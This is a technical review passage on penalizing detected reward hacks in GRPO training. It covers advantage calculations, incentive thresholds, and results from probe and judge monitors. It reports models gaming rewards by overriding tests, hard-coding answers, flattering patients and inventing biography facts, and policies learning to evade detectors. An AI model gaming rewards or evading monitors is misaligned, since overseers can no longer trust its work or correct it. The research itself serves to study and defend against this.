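Subtracting 1 from a flagged attempt's reward cancels it. The group then has two rewards of 1 and six of 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43, so the flagged attempt gets the same advantage as an honest failure. Subtracting 2 gives it a lower advantage than an honest failure. If the penalty is only 0.5, a flagged exploit keeps a positive advantage, so training still reinforces it.

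Cancelling rewards also helps the exploit that the detector missed. Its advantage rises from +1 to +1.73 because fewer attempts in the group now earn a reward.

Dropping the flagged attempts means computing the advantages from the other six. This neither reinforces nor discourages the flagged attempts, so a false alarm wastes a good example but does not push the policy away from it. Subtracting from the flagged attempts' advantages after GRPO has computed them discourages those attempts and leaves the advantages of the other six unchanged.

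Every rule except the audit treats a flagged genuine success the same as a flagged exploit, so if most flags on rewarded attempts are false alarms, a penalty falls mainly on correct work. An audit avoids this but takes more work, and it cannot find missed exploits unless it also covers some unflagged passes. The audit correction that Moya and colleagues proposed also needs a sample of unflagged passes.

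A graded penalty can soften the effect of a false alarm. Wu and Tang call their version Advantage Modification, although it changes the reward before GRPO normalizes it. In the additive form, the penalty is

p = α · max(z, 0)

where z is the attempt's standardized detector score and α sets the strength. Suppose α is 0.5, the flagged exploit has a z of 2, the flagged genuine success has a z of 1, and no other attempt scores above average. The exploit loses its whole reward and gets an advantage of −0.73. The genuine success loses half its reward but keeps an advantage of +0.44. Attempts with below-average scores get no bonus, so the policy gains nothing by pushing an already low score lower.

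### When hacking stops paying

Wong and colleagues use a short calculation to explain when a penalty should work. In their LeetCode environment, a program earns 0.5 for compiling and another 3 for passing the tests, and the penalty for a flag is 3. If a monitor is right 90 percent of the time, a hack earns on average

3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8

The policy solves about 35 percent of the problems around the time hacking takes off, so an honest attempt earns about

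0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25

The last term assumes that the monitor wrongly flags a tenth of all honest attempts, including those that fail. If it flagged a tenth of the correct programs and none of the failed attempts, an honest attempt would earn about 1.45. With no monitor, a hack earns 3.5 and an honest attempt earns 1.55.

The same calculation works for other detectors. Let r be the detector's recall, f its false-alarm rate, s the policy's solve rate, and w the penalty divided by the reward for passing. An honest attempt then earns more than a hack if

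w(r − f) > 1 − s

With a solve rate of 35 percent and a penalty equal to the reward for passing, r − f must exceed 0.65. The table applies this threshold to two real monitors that Wong and colleagues tested and to two simulated ones. The figures for the real monitors come from tests before training.

| Monitor | Recall (r) | False-alarm rate (f) | r − f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, 90% accurate | 90% | 10% | 0.80 |
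| Simulated, 70% accurate | 70% | 30% | 0.40 |
| Qwen3-235B as judge | 67% | 3.5% | 0.64 |
| Probe trained on other kinds of deception | 51% | 9.6% | 0.41 |

The probe was therefore too weak from the start, and the judge was borderline. A larger penalty could compensate, since doubling w raises the probe's figure to 0.83.

The policy's solve rate matters as much as the detector. At a solve rate of 20 percent, a hack and an honest attempt both earn 0.8 on average under the 90-percent monitor. On a task the policy cannot solve, even a perfect detector makes a hack earn less than an honest failure only if the penalty exceeds the reward for passing. GRPO compares attempts at the same task, so an average over all tasks can hide this problem.

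### Real monitors and random errors

Wong and colleagues used these monitors' verdicts as penalties in training, with ten runs per setup. The simulated monitors' verdicts were the true labels with 10, 30 or 50 percent flipped at random. Without a monitor, the model hacked in all ten runs.

Most runs with a penalty from the real probe or judge hacked too. By the end, they solved problems about as well as the untrained model, and far less well than a model trained without the loophole. The simulated monitors with 70 and 90 percent accuracy stopped hacking and preserved learning at least as well as real monitors of equal or higher accuracy. This is surprising for the 70 percent monitor, because the incentive calculation favors the judge over it. The difference is that the simulated monitors' errors are random, so they contain no pattern for the policy to learn.

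A policy trained against a detector can learn to hack without being caught, so the detector's accuracy before training may not predict how well it works during training. The judges GLM 5.1 and Qwen3-235B each caught 67 percent of hacks before training, with similar false-alarm rates. But policies trained with GLM as the monitor solved 19.4 percent of the test problems, compared with 12.7 percent for those trained with Qwen.

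Training a probe on hacks from the same environment worked better. Wong and colleagues trained a probe on examples from three unmonitored runs in which the model had hacked, then used it as a penalty. This suppressed hacking in repeats of those three runs and in seven new ones. The method requires letting the model hack in some runs first, and the probe is trained only on the loophole found in those runs.

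### Dropping attempts and raising penalties

Dropping exploits from the training data can fail to prevent reward hacking even if the detector makes no mistakes. When Wong and colleagues used the true labels to drop every reward hack, hacking still took over in four of ten runs. Their definition of a hack excluded correct programs that also replaced the test function, so these programs stayed in the training data with full reward. Training kept reinforcing the replacement, and nothing penalized hacking. Labeling every use of the loophole as a hack, even when it didn't change the result, would have removed these programs too.

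Penalties worth half the reward for passing did not stop hacking at all, nor did monitors with low recall. Stronger or more frequent penalties stopped more hacking, but they also made avoiding the penalty a larger part of what the policy was trained to do. With a graded probe penalty at twice the reward for passing, 40 percent of runs collapsed, producing few or no correct answers. Many honest attempts lost reward in those runs, so a worthless answer that escaped the penalty could earn more than a real attempt.

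Training on easier problems also reduced hacking when a monitor was in use, which fits the incentive calculation because a higher solve rate raises the expected reward for honest work. Models trained on the easier problems also scored about 4 percentage points higher on the same test problems, even when only runs that had hacked were compared.

Wong and colleagues then combined three changes in two other environments. They lowered the threshold to catch more hacks, used easier training problems, and either used a stronger judge or dropped the attempts a probe flagged instead of penalizing them. In the first environment, a model answered patients' questions and earned partial credit for agreeing with a patient's wrong suggestion. The changes reduced this agreement by about 22 percentage points with the probe and 23 with the judge, to the level of a model trained without the loophole. Although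 the probe had flagged 48 percent of non-hacks in a test before training, dropping the attempts it flagged lowered performance by only about a point.

In the second environment, the reward gave too much weight to detail in short biographies, and the model invented facts. The improved judge eliminated the hacking, but the probe reduced it by only 9 points. Eliminating the hacking recovered only part of the lost accuracy. With the improved judge, 32 percent of the claims in the biographies were correct, compared with 11 percent without a monitor and 49 percent when the reward had no loophole.

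### Filtering examples before reinforcement learning

Exploits sometimes enter training through the examples used for fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. Khalifa and colleagues recommend filtering these examples when a one-time check is feasible, and otherwise penalizing exploits during reinforcement learning. Filtering needs one verdict for each example in a fixed set, while a penalty needs a verdict on every new attempt.

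In experiments, a flat penalty for each detected hack let the true reward recover and keep improving. The benefit carried over to tasks outside training. Qwen2.5-7B's hacking rate fell as the penalty increased, from 38 to 15 percent on HumanEval and from 14 to 3 percent on LeetCode problems. Both methods relied on some information about the true reward or about whether an attempt was a hack, which a developer facing an unknown loophole would not have.

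### Probe penalties at different strengths

Jiang and colleagues used their probes as penalties while training Qwen3-8B on programming problems with read-only tests. At each step, the model made eight attempts at one problem. The reward was

R − λψ

where R is 1 for passing the visible tests and 0 otherwise, ψ is the detector's score between 0 and 1, and λ is the strength of the penalty. GPT-5.4 labeled the passing attempts as honest or cheating.

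After plain GRPO, 82–91 percent of passing solutions to held-out problems were exploits, depending on the setup. With λ at 2 or 10, a probe that read the model's states during code generation reduced this to 1–5 percent. Honest passes rose from 5–8 percent to 27–32 percent of all attempts.

In the setup for the next table, some training problems had a wrong expected answer among their visible tests, so no honest solution could pass. The generation probe here uses an attention layer, and the self-report probe reads the model's state after a question about truthfulness. The figures are averages over the first 120 training steps.

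| Penalty strength (λ) | Exploits among passes, generation probe | Honest passes among attempts, generation probe | Exploits among passes, self-report probe | Honest passes among attempts, self-report probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 81.6% | 8.2% | 81.6% | 8.2% |
| 0.5 | 81.3% | 9.5% | 52.5% | 17.3% |
| 1 | 29.8% | 23.1% | 38.8% | 20.7% |
| 10 | 2.7% | 27.4% | 4.4% | 28.5% |

Some honest passes were incorrect programs. With strong penalties, 16 to 18 percent of attempts were honest and also passed the hidden tests, up from 3 to 6 percent under plain GRPO. Another 9 to 12 percent were honest passes that failed at least one hidden test. These attempts were still rewarded because the penalty applies only to shortcuts and the verifier missed their errors.

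The experiment also favored detection, because it used the prompt that invited hard-coding.

### Why weak penalties leak

With λ at 0.5, the generation probe gave passing exploits an average score of 0.88, so their average reward was 1 − 0.5 × 0.88, or 0.56. Failing attempts scored 0.16 on average, for a reward of −0.08. An honest pass received 0.99, but no honest attempt could pass on problems with a wrong visible test, so cheating still gave the highest available reward on those problems.

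At λ = 1, the average scores were 0.89 for these exploits and 0.05 for failing attempts, so an exploit earned 0.11 on average and a failure −0.05. Exploits still earned more than failures, though by a much smaller margin. For failures to earn more, λ must exceed about 1.2, which is 1 divided by the difference between the two scores. With λ = 2 and the same scores, an exploit would earn −0.78 and a failure −0.10.

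Average rewards do not explain all the results. At λ = 0.5, exploits kept more reward under the self-report probe (0.66) than under the generation probe (0.56), yet the policy trained with the self-report probe cheated less. Jiang and colleagues have no explanation for this. At λ = 1, the policy trained with the generation probe no longer cheated by steps 260 to 360, while half the passes under the self-report penalty were exploits. Honest passes on the solvable problems earned far more reward than exploits, which may have been enough to teach the generation-probe policy to stop cheating on all problems. At λ = 0.5, however, cheating under the generation probe rose to 95 percent of passes by steps 140 to 240.

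### When a strong penalty falls on honest work

Raising λ also increases the penalty for every false alarm. In runs with λ = 10 and correct visible tests, the self-report probe reduced the reward for honest passing attempts by an average of 1.99 units late in the first 120 steps, compared with 0.05 for the generation probe. A pass was worth only 1 unit, so with the self-report probe, an honest success often earned less than submitting nothing.

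Jiang and colleagues continued ten pairs of these runs to step 360. By then, the policies trained with the self-report penalty left the solution file empty in 90 percent of attempts, and their honest passes had fallen to 2.2 percent. The policies trained with the generation-probe penalty passed honestly in 21.8 percent of attempts. Neither group produced an exploit in the final evaluation, so a developer who tracked only exploits would have rated the two penalties equally successful.

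Incomplete labels may have caused much of this damage. The self-report probe was trained on the first round of labels, before they were completed. A version trained on the completed labels kept honest passes at 26.2 percent of attempts over steps 260 to 360, with exploits in only 0.5 percent of passes. But the generation probe in the paired runs was also trained on the incomplete labels, and it did not cause the same collapse.

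A simple detector can also work as a penalty. Over steps 140 to 240, the regression on 22 features of the submitted files kept exploits at 1.2 percent of passes, while 33.3 percent of attempts passed honestly. Over the same steps, the two generation probes had lower rates of honest passes, at 24.5 and 25.6 percent of attempts. A detector based on word frequencies did much worse, and exploits made up 19.8 percent of passes.

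### What developers do

Developers have begun to describe how they use such verdicts. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, for example, describes a coding process that cancels the reward when a judge classifies a passing submission as a hack, as in the row of the first table that subtracts 1. Developers also report exploits by their own models. Wong and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview as a source on models that cheat at machine-learning tasks by using the test data.

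OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system that monitors the company's internal agents in layers. From lowest to highest, the layers are probes that read a model's activations, a model that reviews activity, an agent that investigates, a further automated investigation and a human response. OpenAI evaluates the system with recorded incidents, simulated attacks, audits of current internal traffic and red-teaming. It also identifies the separate problem of monitoring agents without giving them an incentive to evade the monitors.

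This system is meant to let people intervene before an incident escalates, not only to correct rewards. Someone who learns of a loophole can close it. Unlike a penalty, this stops even the exploits that the detector would have missed from earning reward. Wong and colleagues likewise conclude that better monitoring does not replace careful environment design, since none of their methods fully stopped hacking without some loss of performance.
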